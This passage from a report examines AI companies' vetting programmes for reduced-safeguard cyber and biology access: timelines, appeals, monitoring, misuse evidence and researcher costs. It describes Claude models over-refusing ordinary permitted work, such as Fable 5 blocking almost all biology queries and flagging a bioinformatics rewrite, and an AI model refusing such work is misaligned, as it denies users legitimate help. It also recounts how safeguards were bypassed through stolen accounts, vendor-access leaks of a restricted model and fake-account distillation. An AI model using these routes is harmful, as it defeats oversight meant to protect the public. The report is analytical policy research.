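| Anthropic AI for Science | First Monday of each month, according to its help page | Up to 14 days to return signed forms, if Anthropic requests them |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Target of two days | Activation on Enterprise and API accounts |
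| Anthropic Red Team Access | Target of two weeks, but reviews currently take longer | Activation |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | No target; longer than Red Team Access | Activation |
| Anthropic managed services and constrained products | About one week | The organisation needs an approved tier first |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue and Red | No target | Activation; separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
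| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | No target | Requests for more documents |
| GPT-Rosalind | No target | Acceptance of the terms by an owner or administrator |

A constrained product is one built on Claude whose users can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic attributes delays in Red Team reviews to high demand but doesn't publish how long the reviews now take.

OpenAI also offers subsidised Daybreak access to critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. Its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that expressing interest doesn't guarantee "a particular timeline".

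Anthropic notifies successful applicants for its safety credits promptly after the monthly review and doesn't reply to the others. The next review is on 7 December 2026, so an applicant who has heard nothing a week or two later can probably assume a refusal, though an approval email could have gone to spam. Anthropic doesn't reply to people it turns down for AI for Science either.

The companies' own pages disagree on several of these times:

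- **OpenAI credits:** The OpenAI FAQ expects successful applicants to get their credits four to six weeks after the quarter's review is complete. On its application page, OpenAI counts the four to six weeks from the applicant's decision. The application portal gives a maximum of four weeks, according to OpenAI.
- **Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers:** Before October, the target was two business days, as Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* shows. When the three tiers began, it was seven business days for a decision or a request for more information. The separate targets in the table are newer.
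- **AI for Science:** The help page with the monthly schedule still lists the old maximum of $20,000, so the schedule may be out of date too. The official rules from Anthropic don't give a decision date.

### Example: applying just after a quarterly review

Suppose a PhD student applied for OpenAI credits on 1 October 2026, just after the September review. OpenAI doesn't publish the exact dates of its reviews, so assume that the next one ends on 31 December and that the student succeeds:

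- From the application to the end of the review: 91 days
- From the end of the review to the credits: 28 to 42 days
- Total: 119 to 133 days, or 17 to 19 weeks

The credits would arrive between 28 January and 11 February 2027. If OpenAI finished the review on 1 December and issued the credits within four weeks, the student would have them by 29 December, after about 13 weeks.

Suppose the student wants to submit a paper to a conference with a deadline of 28 January. If the review takes all of December, the credits will arrive on the day of the deadline at the earliest. If the student had applied a month sooner, on 31 August, the application would have gone into the September review, and the credits would have arrived by 11 November, at least 11 weeks before the deadline.

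Anthropic reviews applications for its safety credits monthly, so just missing a review causes less delay. Someone who applied on 6 October, the day after that month's review, would have waited 27 days for the next one. The longest possible gap between reviews is five weeks.

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and by early December it also listed GPT-5.6, GPT-6, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2. That is a new version about every two months, so if the student's credits take four months to arrive, as in the slow case, OpenAI could release two new versions during the wait.

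Anthropic has moved at a similar pace. It announced Fable 5 on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and had released Fable 5.1 by early September. Anthropic announced that its cybersecurity programme included Mythos 5.1 on 6 October, and the programme had added Mythos 5.2 by early December.

The student could spend the credits on a newer model, but a study designed around GPT-6 might need new pilot tests and a new budget before it started. An applicant can reduce this problem by proposing to study "the best public model at the time of the experiment" and explaining how the method would carry over.

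### What applicants report

The reports below are anecdotes. People are more likely to write about a surprisingly fast approval or a frustrating delay than about an ordinary decision, so the reports can't show how long a typical application takes.

Anthropic approved some applicants to its earlier, single-tier cybersecurity programme within hours or days. AppSec Santa, a one-person security research practice, applied at noon one day in May 2026 and was approved at 3:27 pm. Helton waited a few days, according to *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. These waits are a poor guide to today's Red Team tier, which requires more evidence and has a backlog.

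In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher says Anthropic approved them instantly, while four or five attempts at OpenAI failed. Persona accepted the researcher's identity, but OpenAI's site then displayed a message that it couldn't verify the identity or that the account was ineligible. A teammate got access after a few attempts on different devices.

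Two more users describe the same error in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*. One had been in the programme since April and was moving to a personal account because a work address didn't support the new security settings. The other saved a technical log showing that OpenAI's system had rated the account eligible but marked the verification as failed. This user accepted that the failure could be correct and asked OpenAI only to confirm that it had recorded Persona's answer properly. Support staff had not answered when the user posted.

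Applicants for OpenAI credits complain mostly about not hearing back. In *Final review pending for a long time*, one applicant reported in September 2024 that their status had been "final review pending" for much longer than the published four to six weeks. Madie, another forum user, applied in early May, heard nothing and eventually submitted a second application. In *Research Access Program*, an applicant received no confirmation email, and a message to the contact address on the form bounced. That person had applied in December, a review month, so the lack of a decision may have been normal.

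OpenAI has also missed its own schedule. On 4 November 2024 it paused applications to update its systems and expected to resume reviews in December, according to a notice in the thread *OpenAI Researcher Access Application Disappeared from SurveyMonkey Apply*. It didn't announce that applications had reopened until 3 February 2025. The applicant who started the thread couldn't find their four-week-old submission on the platform. A user in a later thread on OpenAI's forum complained that the programme had skipped quarters.

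### Appeals and reapplication

Applicants who fail Anthropic's identity check can often fix the problem. They get several attempts, and Anthropic suggests better lighting or a different government ID. Anyone who runs out of attempts can ask for help through a form.

If Anthropic refuses the cybersecurity application itself, the applicant can reapply after seven days, ideally with stronger evidence. The earlier programme had a form for reports and appeals, and Anthropic expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". The current instructions for refused applicants cover only reapplication.

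Applicants can't edit or cancel an application after submitting it. If a testing firm forgets a document and Anthropic refuses the application after two weeks, the firm waits another week and then goes through a second two-week review. The process then takes five weeks instead of two, even if Anthropic meets its targets. Anthropic may ask for the missing document instead, but checking every link and attachment before submitting is safer.

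OpenAI is stricter about Daybreak. Its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. In the forum thread, a support agent wrote that the process "does not support retries or appeals", but OpenAI's current guidance allows another attempt if the site offers one.

Credit applicants have no appeal against a refusal, but they can usually apply again:

- **OpenAI:** Applicants use the same portal and wait for the next quarterly review.
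- **Anthropic's safety credits:** Anthropic welcomes a new application if significant time has passed, but it doesn't define "significant".
- **AI for Science:** Anthropic's decisions are final, and the rules don't mention reapplication.

Appealing an account suspension is a separate process. OpenAI and Anthropic both have forms for users who think their accounts were suspended by mistake. In July 2026 Anthropic added an identity check for a small group of users whose accounts it had flagged but not banned. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the check as a way to let these users appeal instead of suspending them outright. Persona, not Anthropic, stores the ID images, though Anthropic can view them when it reviews an appeal.

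### Monitoring after approval

Anthropic retains data from its cybersecurity programme and uses automated systems to search it for possible misuse. People can review what the systems flag. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't support that human review yet, so Anthropic restricts the programme there. Anthropic is preparing an option called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control.

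Daybreak approval doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps an organisation's data. An organisation that needs zero data retention, under which OpenAI doesn't store its requests and answers, has to arrange it separately and should do so before starting work. API projects that combine zero retention with GPT-6 Cyber generally also need an arrangement called Private Safety Processing.

Monitoring can reveal things that an application doesn't. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, citing the New York Times, reports that Anthropic cut off users who had evaded its geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work. Anthropic acted on a suspicious pattern without knowing whether the users were trying to make a weapon, so monitoring can also flag honest researchers who behave unusually.

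### Losing access

OpenAI's credits expire after 12 months, and Anthropic's AI for Science projects get six months, according to its help page. The published rules for the two cybersecurity programmes don't set a renewal date, so members mainly have to keep up with changing requirements.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw cybersecurity access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI has even wider discretion in biology.

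When an individual loses access to Daybreak Blue over a security setting or a missing hardware key, correcting the problem doesn't automatically restore it. Besides repeating the identity check, the user may have to go through another OpenAI review, with no guarantee of success.

OpenAI removed some users' access to Daybreak Blue after correcting a technical problem in its verification process, and apologised to them. Those users had to reapply under the current requirements, so someone who had qualified under older rules could fail the second time.

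A government can also interrupt access, as the US did with export controls in June 2026. *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Anthropic needed the Commerce Department's permission to restore its models. Researchers with a fixed deadline should therefore record prompts, outputs and model versions as they work, and test in advance whether they could finish the study with another model.

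## Does vetting keep misuse out?

Vetting probably stops some misuse, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much, because no frontier AI company appears to have published the figures needed to measure it. In several of the documented failures, the culprits avoided review by using a stolen login or someone else's access. The damage from a failure also depends on how much the model adds to the misuser's abilities. So far, the evidence that models add a lot is stronger for computer work than for laboratory work.

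### Two kinds of error

A false approval admits someone who intends or later commits misuse. A false rejection refuses a legitimate applicant. Three numbers describe how often each happens:

- *p* is the share of applicants who are malicious
- *s* is the share of malicious applicants that vetting stops
- *f* is the share of legitimate applicants that it refuses

The malicious share of the people approved is then:

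p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The top line counts the malicious applicants who get through, and the bottom line counts everyone who does.

In an invented example, 10,000 people apply, 10 of them malicious, and vetting refuses 80% of the malicious applicants and 10% of the legitimate ones. It would refuse 8 malicious applicants and admit 2, and it would also refuse 999 of the 9,990 legitimate applicants. About one in 4,500 approved users would be malicious, compared with one in 1,000 applicants.

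The programme refuses about 125 legitimate applicants for every malicious one, because so few applicants are malicious.

The table changes one assumption at a time. Fractions are averages over many such programmes.

| Assumption | Malicious applicants stopped | Malicious applicants admitted | Legitimate applicants refused | Malicious share of approved users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 2 | 999 | 1 in 4,500 |
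| Only 1% of legitimate applicants refused | 8 | 2 | 100 | 1 in 4,900 |
| 95% of malicious applicants stopped | 9.5 | 0.5 | 999 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 20% of malicious applicants stopped | 2 | 8 | 999 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10% of malicious applicants stopped | 1 | 9 | 999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 malicious applicants instead of 10 | 80 | 20 | 990 | 1 in 450 |

Cutting false rejections from 10% to 1% admits about 900 more legitimate applicants and barely changes the malicious share, so a high refusal rate is not evidence that a programme is safe. In the fifth row, vetting refuses malicious and legitimate applicants at the same rate, which makes the programme smaller but leaves the malicious share unchanged. A requirement that criminals can meet as easily as honest researchers has this effect.

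### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out people who never apply because they would have to show a passport. If vetting put off another 40 malicious people, it kept 48 out of 50 (96%) away from the programme, rather than 8 out of 10 (80%). However, some of those 40 may have bought a stolen account or used a different model instead.

The formula also treats all misuse as equally harmful. Suppose nine of the ten malicious applicants could each cause $100,000 of damage and the tenth could cause $1 billion. A check that stops the nine and misses the tenth has a 90% success rate but prevents less than 0.1% of the damage. It is plausible that a check would miss the most dangerous applicant, because serious attackers have more time and money to prepare a convincing application. In its August post about biology safeguards, Anthropic warned that sophisticated actors can make dangerous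 tasks look like ordinary research.

Refused applicants can also try again. Anthropic's cybersecurity programme lets them reapply after seven days. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance of success, about half of malicious applicants would get in within three attempts. The real figure should be lower, since a company can recognise a name or document it has already refused, but this helps less against someone with several false identities.

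Monitoring can reduce misuse after access is granted. If it catches one of the two admitted applicants before they do any harm, only one of the original ten succeeds. It can also catch someone who applied honestly and later decided to misuse the model, which no check at the time of application could do.

### Leaked copies

Vetting is weakest when approved users receive a model's weights. In February 2023 Meta began offering its LLaMA language models to researchers for non-commercial work, approving applicants case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on a public forum, so even applicants Meta refused could download them.

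Even a low risk per person adds up when many people receive a model's weights. If 1,000 people each have an independent 0.5% chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak is over 99%. Hosted models avoid this problem because users never receive the weights.

### Stolen accounts and borrowed access

An attacker who steals an approved account skips the vetting. Google's threat intelligence group and its security firm Mandiant warned that criminals were hijacking companies' access to language models (Sugue, 2026, *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*). In some cases the fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day. The victims included banks, retailers and transport companies on several continents.

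The warning was about companies' access to AI models in general, not about accounts with relaxed safeguards.

Unapproved people have also gained access to a restricted model. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum were using Claude Mythos Preview, having gained access on the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

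*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that one member of the group was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one, and that the group also used information from an earlier leak at another company. The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

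Anthropic had chosen its launch partners carefully, but this group appears to have got in through a supplier. The security executive David Lindner pointed out to Fortune that a company that approves 40 organisations may in practice be trusting thousands of their employees. He thought a leak was "bound to happen". He also said that China must already have gained access to the model, but his only evidence was that a group on Discord had done so.

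### False identities

Banning an account can achieve little on its own, as the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February 2026 show. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and whenever Anthropic banned one, another replaced it.

Anthropic tightened its checks, but the fraud continued. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that the company told US senators about another 25,000 fake accounts. It accused Alibaba's Qwen lab of using them for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, so its account isn't neutral. It's also unclear from these numbers how many fake accounts the new checks stopped.

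In April 2026 Anthropic started asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, based partly on informal conversations, describes a grey market that continued to sell access to Claude, sometimes at a tenth of the official price. Its customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, so buying from a reseller is poor evidence that someone wants to cause harm.

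Reselling access still undermines vetting, because the company sees the reseller's account and not the person who wrote the request. The name on the account may belong to someone who has never used the model. If the company bans the account, it punishes the wrong person, and the real user can move to another account.

### Trusted insiders

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory who had worked on anthrax vaccines for years. Ivins died in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

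If the FBI was right, the attacker had a respected employer, expertise, a legitimate research purpose and permission to handle the material. He could have passed every check that AI companies now apply to biologists.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a research review, treats insiders as a separate kind of risk because they can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. For insiders, *s* could be close to zero, and asking for another certificate wouldn't raise it.

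### Errors by the verifier

Sometimes the check itself doesn't work. In 2026, a verification fault led OpenAI to withdraw some Daybreak Blue approvals. The company didn't disclose how many accounts were affected, how long the problem had lasted or whether anyone had misused the access.

Those users had been using the programme under approvals that OpenAI no longer accepted. Many of them may have been suitable, but a malicious user could have benefited from the same fault. A similar error at an outside company that verifies identities for several AI developers could affect all of them at once.

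### How well do DNA suppliers screen their customers?

Companies that sell synthetic DNA have faced a similar problem for longer. Careful suppliers check whether an order matches a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

In a test published in 2024, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT tried to buy fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The result shows that a supplier can screen orders and still ship material that the screening is supposed to catch. Because the buyers were biosecurity researchers, it doesn't show how often a criminal without that background would succeed.

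AI is making it harder to screen the orders. Chan and colleagues note that conventional screening relies heavily on similarity to known dangerous sequences, but AI can design sequences that look quite different. In one benchmark they describe, every AI agent tested did better than the median human expert at several tasks, including evading screening. If software can't reliably recognise a dangerous order, suppliers have to rely more on knowing the customer. AI companies likewise have to rely more on knowing the user when a classifier can't tell an honest request from a malicious one.

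A strict supplier also achieves little if the customer can order from a lax one. Likewise, someone Anthropic refuses can apply to OpenAI. The companies could share the names of people they have caught misusing a model, but a mistake could then shut an honest researcher out of all of them.

### What would a misuser gain in biology?

Wrongly approving an attacker does no harm if the model adds nothing to what they can already do. The best evidence on laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that represent the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and let the other half also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

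Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. People with AI did get further through the procedures, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

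The models ran without safety classifiers, so the participants had something close to reduced-safeguard access. That access didn't make most of them competent in the laboratory. This is reassuring about novices using mid-2025 models, but so few people finished that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. It also can't show what a skilled biologist could do with a model from late 2026.

The effect on computer-based tasks is much clearer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The study covered eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, so a more skilled user could probably have got better results.

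In the same study, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Vetting can't protect information that people can already get from the public version. Anthropic's newer models have stricter filters, and Fable 5 initially blocked almost all biology requests, so approval for relaxed safeguards matters more now than it would have with the models Zhang tested.

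*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger planning study that Amazon ran with a model it had not yet released. In the study, 527 non-experts wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some using the model and others using ordinary internet search. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

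An improvement counted as a material gain only if it was statistically significant, equaled at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a new plan with the model and when they used it to revise an old one. Only the radiological plans met this standard, and biology showed the smallest effect. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a second test. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have worked.

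These three studies are mostly about beginners, who are less likely than experts to pass vetting for a biology programme. Chan and colleagues expect experts to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A state laboratory might gain proportionally less, but even a small improvement could matter because it already has specialists and equipment.

Anthropic's own assessments are more worrying than the trials. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It didn't think the model had reached its threshold for help with novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's later assessment of Mythos 5.1 and urged the company to develop new tests and commission independent risk assessments.

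Independent tests would help because outsiders disagree about how far to trust these warnings. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Anthropic has a commercial reason to make its models sound powerful, but it also lost biology customers by blocking their requests, which suggests that the warnings aren't only marketing.

### What would a misuser gain in cybersecurity?

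An approved account makes a more obvious difference here. In OpenAI's test, the restricted GPT-5.6 Cyber completed almost all the offensive requests, while the public GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none.

Some of the restricted models are also more capable than the public ones. According to Anthropic's system card, Mythos 5 scored far higher than the public Claude Opus 4.8 in tests of skills such as exploit development, but had only a modest lead over Mythos Preview, which the unapproved group had been using since April.

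A lack of laboratory skill stopped most of Hong and colleagues' participants, but hackers can use a model's output without that skill. They still have to find a target and avoid getting caught. Vetting is therefore more urgent for cybersecurity models than the trials suggest it is for biology models, although the worst possible outcome in biology is much more serious.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model without vetting, and the best ones are only months behind the restricted frontier models. An attacker who is willing to wait may get similar help for free. In June, according to Anthropic, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could already find the vulnerabilities that had worried the US government about Fable 5.

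Specialised biology tools are often open as well. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of 57 leading AI tools for biology, which found that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous ones were fully open-source. The survey found no correlation between how useful a tool could be for misuse and how easy it was to get. A biologist with bad intentions may therefore have alternatives to Claude or GPT-Rosalind, though the specialised tools usually do a narrower job and require more expertise.

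A delay of a few months is still valuable if defenders use it. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Once users have installed the fixes, an open-weight model that later finds the same flaws is much less useful to an attacker. The benefit is smaller for organisations that take years to update their software.

Restricting access to a biology model gives defenders time, but biological defences improve more slowly than software defences, which can be updated. A few months might be enough to improve a DNA-screening program, but probably not to develop a vaccine and distribute it worldwide.

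Vetting failures can also shorten the delay. Anthropic warns that models distilled from Claude, meaning trained on its outputs, are unlikely to keep its safeguards, and a developer can publish a distilled model for anyone to download. A fraudulent customer who never asks a dangerous question can therefore still help spread dangerous capabilities.

### The case for vetting

The value of vetting depends on what the company would do without it. Even mediocre vetting reduces misuse if the company would otherwise give everyone the relaxed model. If it would otherwise block everyone, vetting slightly increases the risk of misuse, because it lets some people in, but it also makes legitimate research possible. Anthropic's biology programme is an example of the second case, because the public Fable models blocked professional biology work before the programme existed.

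Vetting also makes monitoring workable. Suppose an automated monitor wrongly flags one user in 1,000. It would produce 100,000 false alarms among 100 million users, far too many for experts to investigate properly, but only about nine among the roughly 9,000 people approved in the original example. Staff could look at each case and compare the person's requests with what they had applied to do.

The company also knows an approved user's employer and can ask for proof that a system's owner agreed to a test. OpenAI made a similar argument in May, when it paired its most permissive model with stronger verification, limits on approved uses and monitoring for misuse. It expects to broaden access as these measures improve.

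A real name also gives the police somewhere to start after an incident, unless the user has bought another person's identity.

Monitoring can sometimes expose people who lied about who they were. In the February distillation cases, Anthropic used data about requests to trace some DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and matched other accounts to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still under way. All three campaigns had got past the checks on new accounts, so Anthropic found them by watching what the accounts did.

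### The missing data

Companies publish examples of fraud they have caught, but these don't show how much fraud went undetected. A rise in banned accounts could mean that there are more fraudsters, that detection has improved, or that the company is banning more honest people by mistake.

A useful report would give the number of applications, approvals and refusals for each tier, and the number of approved accounts that later misused the model. The company could estimate its false rejections by asking independent experts to review a random sample of refused applications. It could do all of this without naming applicants or describing its fraud checks.

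Comparing misuse before and after vetting would be hard because confirmed cases are rare. If a programme had four cases one year and two the next, the difference could easily be chance. The company might also have found fewer cases because its monitoring got worse.

Test applications would give a more direct answer, as the MIT orders did for DNA suppliers. An outside evaluator could agree on the rules with a company's leadership and then submit 50 realistic fake applications without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers stopped 40, the estimate for *s* would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The evaluator could publish that figure and give only the company the details of the ten that got through.

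## What does vetting cost legitimate researchers?

The burden of vetting on legitimate researchers is about as poorly measured as the misuse that vetting is meant to stop. The best figures are on blocked requests and unrepeatable experiments, and they cover filters and hosted models in general, not vetting alone. Nobody appears to have surveyed a representative sample of applicants.

In this table, "measured" means someone counted many cases, "documented" means a written rule or a specific event, and "anecdote" means an impression or an unverified report.

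| Cost | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Published review schedules; users' posts about longer waits | Documented schedules, but only anecdotes about actual waits |
| Refusal without reasons | Anthropic's rule for its safety credits | Documented |
| Blocked work | Anthropic's tests of its biology filter; researchers' own accounts | Measured by the company; documented |
| Fear of suspension | Discussions among AI safety researchers | Anecdote, plus documented suspensions |
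| Lost independence | Confidentiality terms | Documented, but the effect on findings is unknown |
| Results that nobody can repeat | An audit of 74,029 papers | Measured for hosted models in general |

### Unexplained refusals and who gets access

Waiting for a decision can make a researcher miss a deadline. An unexplained refusal can also lead them to waste time on another application, because they can't tell whether a document was missing or the company will never support their topic. Anthropic doesn't write to the people it turns down for its safety credits because it sometimes receives thousands of applications in a single week.

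When companies don't reply to applications, people also suspect favouritism. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported a "strong impression" among AI safety researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into the company's programmes. It also suggested that companies might not reply because they had too few staff for the number of applications. This evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. But one of Anthropic's current routes does require a personal contact, because only an employee who already works with a researcher can request an exemption from the usage policy.

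*Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest thing to a study of who gets access. This audit identified the models used in papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and measured how evenly institutions shared that use. It used the Gini index, which is 0 when every institution has an equal share and approaches 1 when one institution has everything. For closed commercial models, the index fell from 0.98 in 2021 to about 0.82 in 2026, roughly the same as for small open-weight models. It was still 0.90 for the largest open-weight models, which need expensive hardware.

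Requiring an ordinary API account therefore seems to exclude fewer institutions than the cost of running a large model does. The audit covers published papers, mostly ones that used ordinary access, so it can't show which researchers the companies refused or which gave up before applying.

### What the 85% cut implies about biology false alarms

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a new classifier had reduced biology-related diversions from Fable 5 to a weaker model by about 85% in its own tests. Anthropic also checked that the new classifier would still generally stop harmful and dual-use research requests. If it does, about 85% of the earlier diversions were false alarms by the company's later standard. The real share could be higher, because the new classifier still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, or lower, if it misses some dangerous requests that the old one caught.

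This figure doesn't show what proportion of harmless biology requests the old filter blocked, because Anthropic hasn't published the total number of harmless requests. But the company acknowledged launching Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked", so for a working biologist the proportion must have been close to 100% at first. IntuitionLabs cites Anthropic as saying that false alarms occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. Both can be true, since most people weren't asking about biology.

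The August change helped some users far more than others. IntuitionLabs gives the reduction in all diversions, not just biology ones, for four Anthropic products. The last column is an estimate that assumes biology diversions fell by 85% in each product and other diversions stayed the same.

| Product | Fall in all diversions | Estimated share that had been about biology |
|---|---|---|
| Claude app | 67% | 79% |
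| Cowork | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code | 17% | 20% |
| Claude Platform (the API) | 7% | 8% |

People asking health questions in the app gained the most. Researchers who run experiments through the API gained much less, because other filters probably caused most of their diversions.

Anthropic defends the original, broad filter by saying that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by weeks or months, and that it thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic. That is a reasonable argument, but nearly all the burden fell on biologists, who had no general programme to apply to at the time.

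### Blocked projects

The original filter affected even work on software for analysing RNA sequencing data. In *Fable is not a useful model*, genomics researcher Patro (2026) describes trying to rewrite salmon, a widely used program of this kind, in another programming language. Patro had already converted several of the lab's other programs with help from Anthropic's Opus models. When Patro gave Fable 5 detailed instructions for salmon, it immediately flagged them as a safety concern and offered to pass them to Opus 4.8. Patro lost some preparation time and couldn't use the best model, but later completed the rewrite.

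Earlier filters caused similar problems. In April 2026 users filed more than 30 complaints about Claude Code on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, according to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*. The complaints involved computational structural biology, cybersecurity teaching material and even prompts in Russian. People who weren't blocked had no reason to post, so the number doesn't show how common the problem was.

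Later models may still stop some biologists. In November, Stephen Turner got Fable 5.2 to build a working DNA-sequencing simulator from a single prompt, but he warned that "any real bio work" would probably hit a guardrail (*Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, 2026). This is one user's expectation, not a test result.

People moved to a weaker model may lose little in some kinds of work. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises a study by Yining Hua of Harvard that used the suspension of Fable 5 in June as a natural experiment. Developers who had to go back to older models, mostly Opus 4.8, got about as much code accepted into their projects as before. Routine programming is a poor guide to virology or exploit development, though, where the weaker model may be unable to do the task or may also refuse it.

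### Criticism of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Security researchers have criticised the programme both for blocking harmless work and for being too easy to get into. In April 2026, Helton reported that Claude Code had refused to help find patterns in the settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Anthropic approved Helton's application a few days after the refusal. Helton wrote that the verification "wasn't exactly robust", and that the model still produced a type of code that the programme prohibits.

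Helton compared the programme to "know your customer" rules, which require banks to identify their customers and look for unusual behaviour. A bank can't escape liability by deliberately ignoring what a customer does. Helton wondered whether an AI company's checks would help it in court if they didn't work.

AppSec Santa, the one-person practice that was blocked in the morning and approved the same afternoon, described the system as "capability-blind at first contact". Anthropic approved the same researcher for the same work once it knew who was asking.

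Approval didn't always end the blocks. Some of the April complaints came from people whose exemptions didn't work through the API. A September approval email from Anthropic, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), warned that legitimate work might still occasionally be blocked. It linked to a form for reporting mistaken blocks and limited the approval to the uses described in the application.

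Anthropic's three tiers, introduced on 6 October, address part of this criticism. Organisations that want to do offensive work must now supply much stronger evidence, and every tier includes Mythos models. But Anthropic still warns that its filters may block work that a tier allows.

The improved vetting also reduced what independent researchers are allowed to do. The September email had covered "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" under a single level of access. On the newer models, Anthropic reserves penetration testing and exploit development for organisations. Approved individuals can now use more capable models, but for fewer kinds of work.

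In the largest protest, nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the Trump administration to lift its June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, said the order set a precedent that "American models can't do defensive security research". The signatories also criticised Anthropic, calling Fable's strict guardrails a "source of humor" among security professionals on launch day, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

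### Fear of suspension and lost independence

A researcher who tests a model's safeguards usually has to break the company's rules to do it. Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that the risk of suspension discouraged useful research, because losing an account also stops the researcher's other work. They thought some researchers were choosing safer topics as a result, such as testing a model's text when its images posed a greater risk. Others shared their findings only with close contacts because they didn't know what they could publish.

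Most of this evidence is anecdotal, and better evidence is hard to get because researchers rarely write about studies they decided not to do. The account suspensions are better documented. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2024 article by Gary Marcus and Reid Southen as evidence that researchers had lost accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Southen also co-wrote the Longpre paper, so the article isn't independent confirmation.

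Researchers can avoid some of the risk by joining an official programme, but they may have to give up some independence. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement can be a problem for a doctoral student, whose thesis has to be public. It could also limit what others learn about a model, if the researchers who know most about its flaws can't discuss them freely. Nobody appears to have measured whether such agreements change what researchers report.

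### Results that nobody can repeat

Dong and colleagues found 20,575 papers that used at least one closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026:

- 71.6% of these papers used a model version that its developer had marked for retirement or already shut down.
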